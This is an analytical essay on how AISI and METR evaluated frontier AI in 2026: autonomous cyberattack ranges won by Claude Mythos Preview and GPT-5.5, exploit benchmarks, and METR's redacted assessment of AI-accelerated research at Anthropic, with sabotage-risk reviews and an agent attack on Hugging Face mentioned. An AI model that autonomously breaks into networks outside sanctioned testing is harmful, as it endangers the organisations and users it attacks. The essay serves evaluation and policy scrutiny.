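The public first learned of the model on 26 March, when Fortune published *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic had accidentally left nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement, in a data store that anyone could search. The software behind its blog made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting, and the company blamed human error.

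The draft called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It also set out a plan to give defenders early access so they could strengthen their code first. When Nolan asked about it, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a model it considered "a step change". The leak came from the developer's own website, so an evaluator could not have prevented it even with perfect security.

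On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and a programme to use it defensively. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days. It did not plan a general release, because it first needed safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs.

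Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described a few that maintainers had already patched, such as a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text describing the flaw. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the text, anyone can check that it produces the same hash. An evaluator could use this method to keep its findings secret and later prove what it had found and when.

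### What AISI measured

AISI had tested the model in two ways before its release. One was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

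The challenges test skills separately, but real attackers have to combine them, so AISI also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

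The model could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so AISI learned little about how well the model could attack industrial equipment.

At the end of April, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the earlier GPT-5.4. The Mythos Preview score is lower than the 73% AISI had published two weeks before, perhaps because the set of tasks had changed.

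In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better on both ranges. The table combines the April results with those in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, April | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 in April, 3 of 10 in May | 6 of 10 |
| Completed Cooling Tower | Never | Never | Never | 3 of 10 |

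AISI concluded from the newer version that a notable jump can happen without a new model release. As with o3, readers need to know which version the evaluator tested.

### Three successes in ten attempts

Ten attempts is a small sample, so the model's true chance of completing the range could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. This is the 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 10, assuming the chance is the same on every attempt. If the chance were 6.7%, the model would complete three or more attempts in ten only 2.5% of the time. If it were 65.2%, the model would complete three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

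The completions alone don't prove that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6. If the two models were equally good and three of their 20 attempts (10 each) happened to succeed, all three would belong to Mythos Preview 10.5% of the time (120 of the 1,140 possible combinations). All three were equally likely to belong to Opus 4.6, so chance would produce a split this lopsided 21% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%, which would have required five completions by Mythos Preview and none by Opus 4.6.

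The improvement from three completions to six is even weaker evidence, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time.

AISI had also given GPT-5.4 ten attempts with the same computing budget, and it never finished. Including those attempts brings the two older models' failures to 20. The chance that all three successes would fall to Mythos Preview by luck then drops to 3%.

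The average number of steps is more informative than the number of completions because it reflects how far every attempt got, including those that stopped just short of the end. AISI's chart showed the best and worst attempts but not the ones in between, so readers can't calculate the standard error exactly. If attempts by the same model typically varied by about six steps, the six-step gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 would be 2.2 times its standard error, just enough to count as significant. AISI could have settled the question by publishing the number of steps in each attempt, which would not have helped an attacker.

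More attempts would also have settled it. With 20 attempts per model, six completions against none would have been clear evidence. But each attempt could use 100 million tokens, which would cost at least $2,500 at Anthropic's list price for partners.

### How far ahead of the trend

AISI also measures time horizons for hacking tasks, defined as the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. METR usually uses 50%. In November 2025 AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were the start of a faster trend or a one-time departure from the old one.

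The earlier trend seems fairly solid, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out. The size of the jump is much less certain. AISI had only six tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so nobody can tell how much harder the tasks would have to be before the model began to fail.

METR had the same problem with its own tasks. It tested an early version of the model during a limited period in March and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. METR added the result to its public chart on 8 May, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's policy is to wait until a model is public before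 publishing results, so it apparently counted Anthropic's announcement as making the model public, even though most people still couldn't use it.

METR's estimate alone would not have established a jump. Opus 4.6, released two months before the announcement, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. AISI calculated from METR's data that time horizons on software tasks were doubling roughly every four months, so ordinary progress would have brought the figure to about 17 hours by April.

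*Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on LessWrong, extrapolated from an index of benchmark scores to estimate the model's horizon at 87 hours, well outside METR's interval. METR was right to stop at "at least 16 hours", because it had almost no tasks long enough to check a higher figure.

The strongest evidence that something had changed is that several kinds of test gave consistent results and a second company's model soon did almost as well. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI saw a broader trend of hacking ability increasingly emerging as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. If so, evaluators should expect such jumps even from models that nobody trained to hack.

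### What AISI published and what it left out

AISI named the model and gave its scores, the number of attempts, the computing budget and earlier models' results. It outlined the range and referred readers to a technical paper for more. The April report contained no prompts, transcripts or attack code. AISI disclosed that a jump had occurred, how large it was and in what domain, but withheld most of what an attacker could have copied. Anthropic had already announced the model and its hacking ability, so the report gave attackers little new information. It gave defenders confirmation from a body that wasn't selling the model.

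AISI left out some details that would have been harmless to publish. It gave no confidence interval for the three completions and did not explain the terms on which Anthropic had provided the model. It also did not include a redaction statement, which says whether the developer removed anything and whether the conclusions depend on what was removed.

AISI disclosed the limits of its tests. The ranges had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real companies often use, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI had also given the model network access and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business systems on its own, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

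The report ended by advising organisations to install security updates regularly, control who has access to what, configure systems securely and keep comprehensive logs. It also directed them to Cyber Essentials, a scheme run by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). These measures also protect against human attackers, so organisations that followed the advice would have benefited even if AISI had overestimated the model.

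AISI was slower to publish its trend. In February it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, which it described as an internal estimate, and the public seems to have learned of it only in May. AISI tracks the trend to help governments prepare, so British officials presumably knew earlier. AISI may have wanted to check the figure first, but companies could have used it in February to plan their security budgets, and a growth rate is of almost no use to an attacker.

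### How banks, governments and the press reacted

The US government acted before AISI published anything. On 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of several large banks to an urgent meeting about the model. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that they wanted the banks to know about the risks and take precautions. The Bank of Canada met with Canada's major banks that Friday, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting.

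Anthropic had been discussing the model with US officials before the announcement, although it was fighting the Trump administration in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said Anthropic had agreed to delay public release "until our officials have figured everything out".

All this happened while the main public evidence still came from the company that built the model. If the company had exaggerated its claims, regulators on both sides of the Atlantic would have spent their time on the wrong problem. AISI's report came too late to inform the first meetings, but it gave everyone who had not been invited an independent assessment.

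Some journalists reported both AISI's findings and their limits. UC Today, for example, noted that the model finished the simulated attack in only a minority of attempts and still struggled with harder scenarios. Others focused more on Anthropic's motives.

### The marketing objection

The security writer Bruce Schneier and Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, both described the restricted release as marketing. Mythos Preview had found just one minor flaw in Stenberg's code, whereas other AI tools had earlier found "a dozen or more", though he accepted that those might have been easier to find. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a writer with a background in penetration testing, collects these objections and the replies to them. The Decoder also noted that OpenAI had once described its model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release.

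Anthropic had something to gain from the publicity. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing about a week before releasing a related model to the public in June.

But curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and it does far less than a browser or an operating system, so there are fewer places for flaws. The model did much better on Firefox, which is more complicated. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in the browser in April, and Mythos Preview had found 271 of them. That was more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found in an earlier version.

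The security company XBOW tested the model with a team of ten experts and called it "a major advance". The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the model missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6. XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. So Anthropic benefited from a largely true claim, though its model was not the best choice for every job.

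### Whether cheaper models could find the same flaws

Stanislav Fort, whose company AISLE sells an AI system that finds and fixes software flaws, raised a more technical objection. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave eight smaller models the piece of code from the FreeBSD operating system that contained the most serious flaw in Anthropic's announcement. All eight spotted it, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. One model fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and another worked out part of it.

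Fort concluded that the system built around a model matters more than the model. He worried that so much attention to a restricted model might discourage organisations from using security tools they could already buy.

Fort's test was much easier than the one Mythos Preview had faced. He had already picked out the relevant code, and his OpenBSD prompt included a hint about where the problem was. He said he had not shown that small models could find and exploit the flaws unaided. After a reader challenged him, he gave six of the models a repaired version of the FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one consistently recognised that the flaw was gone. A tool that keeps reporting flaws in safe code would overwhelm maintainers with false alarms.

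The security company Semgrep used a method closer to Anthropic's own. It gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files containing the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw. The gap also looks wider when models have to build an attack. On ExploitBench, a test that uses known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview gained full control in 16 to 18 of 41 cases, while GPT-5.5 did so in one or two.

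Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, replied that his company's system had found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic finished scanning it. This supports his view that good tools can partly make up for a weak model. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* said such results undermined the model's exclusivity, but did not dispute its overall performance.

This argument is partly about elicitation, as it was when better tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score. AISI's comparison is more useful here than Anthropic's list of flaws because AISI ran older models on the same range with the same token budget. The new model got further, but AISI did not test how far the older models would have got inside a specialised system like AISLE's.

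If Fort is even partly right, restricting Mythos Preview protected people less than Anthropic hoped, because attackers could already find many flaws in other ways. That makes AISI's public advice more valuable, since it applied whichever model an attacker used.

### Who got the head start

Anthropic wrote that Glasswing gave the most important defenders "an asymmetric advantage". Some of those defenders were among the world's richest companies and had competitors without access. JPMorganChase was a launch partner, and four or five other large banks got a private government briefing, but smaller banks had to rely on the news. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a legal commentary on that briefing, proposes a formal procedure for such meetings. The Decoder reported in May that Anthropic was withholding the model from China and apparently from the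 EU.

The partners' software runs on billions of other people's devices, so when the partners fix flaws in it, their customers benefit too. The first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Independent security firms checked most of a sample of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious. About 91% of those checked were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

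Finding the flaws was easier than fixing them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious ones to open-source maintainers, who had so far patched 75. Another 827 confirmed flaws were still unreported. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time. Companies fixing their own code moved much faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks even with a weaker model that any business customer could use. The head start therefore helped well-staffed companies most, as the critics had feared.

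Anthropic widened access gradually. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join. By October the company had replaced the original arrangement with three levels of access that security professionals could apply for.

### How long the restriction lasted

On 30 April, AISI found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview. Willison (2026) pointed out that day that GPT-5.5 was already on general release. Judging by AISI's tests, the restriction on Mythos Preview had therefore kept this level of hacking ability from the public for barely three weeks. GPT-5.5 was weaker at building attacks from newly found flaws, so the restriction kept Mythos Preview's level of skill in that area from the public for longer.

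On 22 May Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such models safely, but on 9 June it released one. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had changed course. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had filters that blocked most risky requests about hacking and biology and passed them to a weaker model. Vetted partners received a separate version, Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had tested the filters extensively, and its head of product management for research conceded that they would block some harmless requests at first.

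Filters work only while the developer runs the model. In July AISI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking. On that estimate, an open-weight equivalent of April's Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026, so defenders who learned of the jump in April would have at least four months to prepare. If AISI and Anthropic had kept quiet until the safeguards were ready in June, defenders would have had two months less.

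AISI kept its promise to build harder tests. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which it published on 1 December, describes a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, broke in on every completed run. In April AISI could not say how such a model would fare against a better-protected network, and less than eight months later it had a partial answer. Organisations reassured by the April caveat needed to hear this as clearly as the original warning.

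## METR inside Anthropic in 2026: the conclusion published, most of the evidence redacted

AISI measured one model from the outside, whereas in August 2026 METR began to study a whole company. It asked how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI doing part of the research. This matters because a company whose models help to build their successors could keep getting faster. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR was free to publish this conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

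### How METR's terms changed

At first METR needed a developer's approval to publish its findings, including its March 2023 report on its pilots with GPT-4 and Claude. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with a developer. The other three covered publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, so METR didn't need permission.

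METR later began reviewing the companies' own safety reports, which let it see what they withheld from the public. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might act on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe. METR warned that its methods would not yet work if a developer tried to game the review. In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, including the redactions in the public version (METR, 2026).

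A company can also keep evidence from readers without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that Anthropic's February risk report contained no specific redactions to comment on. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

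METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, jointly assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI under better terms. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report. According to METR, the companies could not veto the public report or change its conclusions. In the redaction statement, METR said that no company had removed anything important to the conclusions, except where the text noted it.

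However, the redaction statement applied only to the companies that stayed in the exercise. If a fifth company had joined, seen an alarming draft and withdrawn, readers would have had no way to know. METR could prevent this by naming the participants before testing starts, when no company has a bad result to hide, so that any company that withdrew would have to explain why.

METR set out its principles for this kind of work on 14 October 2026. Under them, METR has the right to disclose whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. METR had weaker terms for its review that month of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could veto the review, although it let METR publish it in full.

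| METR's work | What the company could block | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots with GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | All the findings | Nothing without permission |
| Four-company report, May 2026 | Its own non-public evidence | Whether important evidence was missing, but not whether a company had left |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | The whole review, or any part of it | That Anthropic had a veto and redacted nothing |
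| Assessment inside Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |

The November terms still let Anthropic remove a great deal, but it could not hide that it had done so.

### Eleven weeks at the company

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and named AI building the next generation of AI as his first concern. The company also promised stronger outside assessment. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR "employee-like access" so that evaluators would understand the company's systems nearly as well as its own staff.

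METR's team worked from 12 August to 29 October. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment by the AI news site Bot Mutiny, reports that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews with staff. The team saw benchmark scores for internal models, measurements from different stages of training, figures for computing power and headcount, and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

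METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access still exceeded METR's expectations. The team worked from records and interviews, and did not request or receive permission to try the unreleased models. It could check whether Anthropic's figures agreed with each other and with what staff said, but it did not measure the newest models itself.

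The records included the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Outsiders usually date a model from its public release, but staff may start using it for research months earlier, and some models are never released. The internal dates let METR put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

### How METR estimated the pace

The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's original index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so success on a hard benchmark counts for more.

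METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic would make as much progress in a year as it would have made in about 23 months at the earlier rate, with a range of 18 to 34 months across the confidence interval.

The true uncertainty is larger than that interval suggests. As Brinsa points out, the interval allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models to include. The scale is also a problem, because an index of ability has no natural unit and METR had to assume how task difficulty is distributed.

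Suppose Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points in the year after. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the index assumes, those 19 points might represent no more progress than 11 points lower down the scale, and the acceleration would almost disappear. Across the alternatives METR tried, the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of them fitted the data about equally well, so METR could not tell from the data which was right.

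When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case the lower figure is probably the misleading one.

The unreleased models helped clarify whether Mythos Preview was a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend, which AISI had been unable to determine in the spring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could still support the case for a single step at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made that explanation much less plausible. Outsiders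 could not have done this analysis because they did not know how good the internal models were or, in some cases, that they existed.

METR's headline conclusion also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. A speed-up of 1.3 times would be modest, and hiring might explain it. If the figure were 3, everyone outside the company would have much less time to prepare than past progress suggests.

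### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about how much was due to AI.

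The interviews suggest how AI might have helped. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Even if the employees were right about their own work, the company would not be moving 12 times faster. An experiment that takes an hour to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and someone still has to choose which experiments to try. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

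The 80% figure is easy to misread. If Anthropic's pace had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the company would have moved at 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI. That help would therefore have made it about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2). AI's full effect would be larger, because models were already helping a little before October 2025.

METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's benchmarks are running out of questions that its models can't answer. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that nobody knows how well the finding applies to more complicated work. He still considers it significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That forecast is probably the most important one in the assessment, and Anthropic redacted most of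 the reasoning behind it.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement. According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. METR did not endorse that reason.

METR opened the report with a statement disclosing how much of the key evidence was redacted. It added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that the table, together with notes in the text, covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

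The table below compares METR's published findings with what its own table lists as withheld.

| Subject | What METR could tell readers | What it had to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | Its estimate of 1.9, and how other assumptions changed it | Key intermediate measures |
| Causes of the speed-up | That faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and that AI probably accounted for about 80% | Estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more from the same computing power |
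| Bottlenecks | That it saw no obvious one that would prevent further acceleration over the next year | The details |
| Future models | That Anthropic had shown it forecasts | The forecasts |

This is much more useful than a blacked-out page because readers can see that the estimate of past progress is fairly open to checking, while the judgments about its causes and about the coming year depend heavily on hidden evidence. Someone who distrusts METR could ignore the 80% figure and still use the 1.9 figure.

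But METR also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about them. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgment on a question that divided the people who had seen all the evidence. If the redacted evidence had been a single measurement, readers would have had to trust only that METR had copied it correctly.

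Mowshowitz infers that the benchmark analysis is only the part of the argument that METR was allowed to publish, and that the full case is stronger. He may be right, but outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished case is strong or weak. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", and other people might have read the same evidence differently.

### What Anthropic said about the factor of two in August

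METR's visit also showed how Anthropic had described the same speed-up to the public. On 14 August, two days after METR's team started work, Anthropic published a risk report covering the period up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that the company had no plans to release.

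Benzinga's news story *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to the company's products. Anthropic also said that AI assistance had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The size of the speedup mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a capability threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research.

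Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report that was less definite. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

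METR criticised the public wording in a separate review published on the same day as its main assessment. It thought the report had understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The wording mattered because METR thought the July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public sentence was probably accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic believed its estimate erred on the high side. But a reader told "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. Anthropic could have written that the figure was probably just under 2 and possibly above it. That would have revealed nothing about how it trains its models, so the usual reasons for confidentiality don't explain why the public version left out that uncertainty.

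METR had already found problems with how Anthropic reported this risk. In its May review of the February risk report, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It asked Anthropic to report measures that would give earlier warning.

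By August, such measures were more necessary because Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, notes that for this reason the company kept its rating for automated research at "low" with noticeably less conviction. The private report at least contained a leading indicator, but the public did not learn its value, nearly two, until METR's review came out 83 days later.

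On 10 November, Anthropic changed its public position and stated in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy counts an expected speed-up as well as an observed one, so Anthropic could accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that its July models had already crossed it.

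The filing came five days after METR's assessment, but Anthropic has not said whether METR influenced it. Anthropic was already studying the question, and any company that wants to sell shares has its own reasons to describe such a change carefully.

METR's "about twice as fast" does not directly refute Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", because the two claims use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's pace in October with its pace before October 2025. Anthropic's August statement compared its pace in July with what it would have been without AI. On METR's central guesses, the additional help from AI made the company about 1.7 times as fast in October. Counting the help it was already getting, the total could be above or below two. METR's complaint about the wording is stronger because it relies on Anthropic's own private estimate.

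### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra of METR, speaking only for herself, argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She accepts that outside scientists will have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but she doesn't think they should also have to trust its judgment on difficult scientific questions. She thinks they should be able to read the report and form their own view.

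She argues, in part, that companies need to learn from one another. If a company finds a better way to monitor its models, competitors need the details to try it. Sharing them privately is awkward and legally risky, and past attempts have been very difficult, so companies mostly learn from what their rivals publish.

This reason is much weaker for the evidence in the November assessment. Learning how to monitor its models makes a rival safer, but learning which research methods are working may only help it develop AI faster, which is the reason Anthropic gave for the redactions. Cotra's argument is strongest for evidence about safety practices. If an evaluator puts that evidence in the same report as evidence about research methods, a company can more easily withhold both.

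She also wants to bring in scientists who don't work for AI companies. They would suffer if people lost control of AI but gain much less than employees do when development speeds up, so they might weigh safety against speed differently. Outsiders could take some part in the debate about the November assessment because METR published its benchmark analysis, which let them dispute the assumptions, but they could not do the same for the bottlenecks.

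Publishing evidence also lets people judge the evaluator. Without it, a company could hire a friendly or incompetent evaluator and nobody would notice. METR published some of what a critic would need, including the alternative estimates, the 1.4 and the fact that its team was not unanimous. An evaluator that wanted only to impress readers might have published only the 1.9. But outsiders can't check whether METR weighed the redacted evidence well.

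Cotra accepts less than complete openness because evaluators have limited time and companies have trade secrets. Her example of good practice is METR's report on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR withheld its prompts and code, but Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the incident about as well as she could. By METR's own account, its assessment of Anthropic did not meet that standard.

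Her own reaction to METR's assessment complicates the argument, because it suggests that the published part may have been enough for deciding whether to take precautions now. According to Mowshowitz, she read the report's verdict and partial evidence alongside Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold already. Anthropic announced within days that it had.

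The redacted part matters more for deciding how long those precautions have to last. The acceleration may fade if computing power is about to become a bottleneck, but if nothing is likely to slow it, governments and other companies have less time than past trends suggest. METR could give them its opinion, but they could not make their own forecast from the same facts.

### Anthropic's case for confidentiality

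Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It proposes giving evaluators deep access and having them share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" with the public. Without confidentiality, the company would probably have shown METR much less. METR might then have had only public models to analyse, and could have missed the evidence that the trend had changed.

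Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended the redactions after the report came out. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and admitted the redactions made its work harder to check. But he argued the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Mowshowitz, who is usually alarmed about the pace of AI, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report at all.

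This argument is persuasive for some of the material. A rival could learn how much it stood to gain from better methods from an estimate of algorithmic progress, and what to do from an account of how Anthropic had removed a bottleneck. Whether such facts would speed up competitors is a separate question. But none of them would help someone make a weapon, so the justification depends almost entirely on competition between developers.

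The case for redaction is weaker for broad conclusions, such as whether the company expects to run into a bottleneck within a year. Redaction also requires the public to trust the company, which has the most to gain from secrecy. A company might redact a figure because it would help competitors or because it would alarm regulators, and readers could not tell which. METR could say that something was missing, but it did not judge in its statement whether each deletion was necessary.

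Companies can also quickly change their minds about what is too sensitive to publish. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published how his company's pretraining loss had changed over several years. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. He proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on this measure, and wait at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to continue.

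Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, acknowledging that companies rarely share this kind of data. METR saw pretraining measurements during its visit, but neither METR nor Anthropic has said whether this curve was among the redacted material. Anthropic was evidently willing to publish sensitive training data once a competitor had done so and both saw a use for it. If several companies publish the same measure together, they may not need some of the redactions that seem necessary when only one company is under examination.

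Anthropic could also let a second evaluator or a government institute read METR's full report and state whether the evidence supports the conclusions, without publishing the redacted parts. Microsoft's team did something similar with its screening data, letting a nonprofit vet readers. A second opinion would be especially valuable here because the first set of experts disagreed. Mowshowitz goes further and wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

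The parties could also agree on a date for reviewing the redactions. The field moves quickly, so information about a training method may be valuable for only a few months, but the published terms do not require Anthropic to restore what it removed.

### Whether METR is independent

The writer SE Gyges objects that METR is not independent, and several details in the assessment support this. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. That was a reasonable precaution, but evaluators and developers still recruit from the same small group of specialists.

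Access is a more serious problem for METR's independence than money. Anthropic says independent evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they assess. METR meets the financial part fairly well, but it can't study unreleased models or internal research unless a company gives it access. METR conceded in the assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

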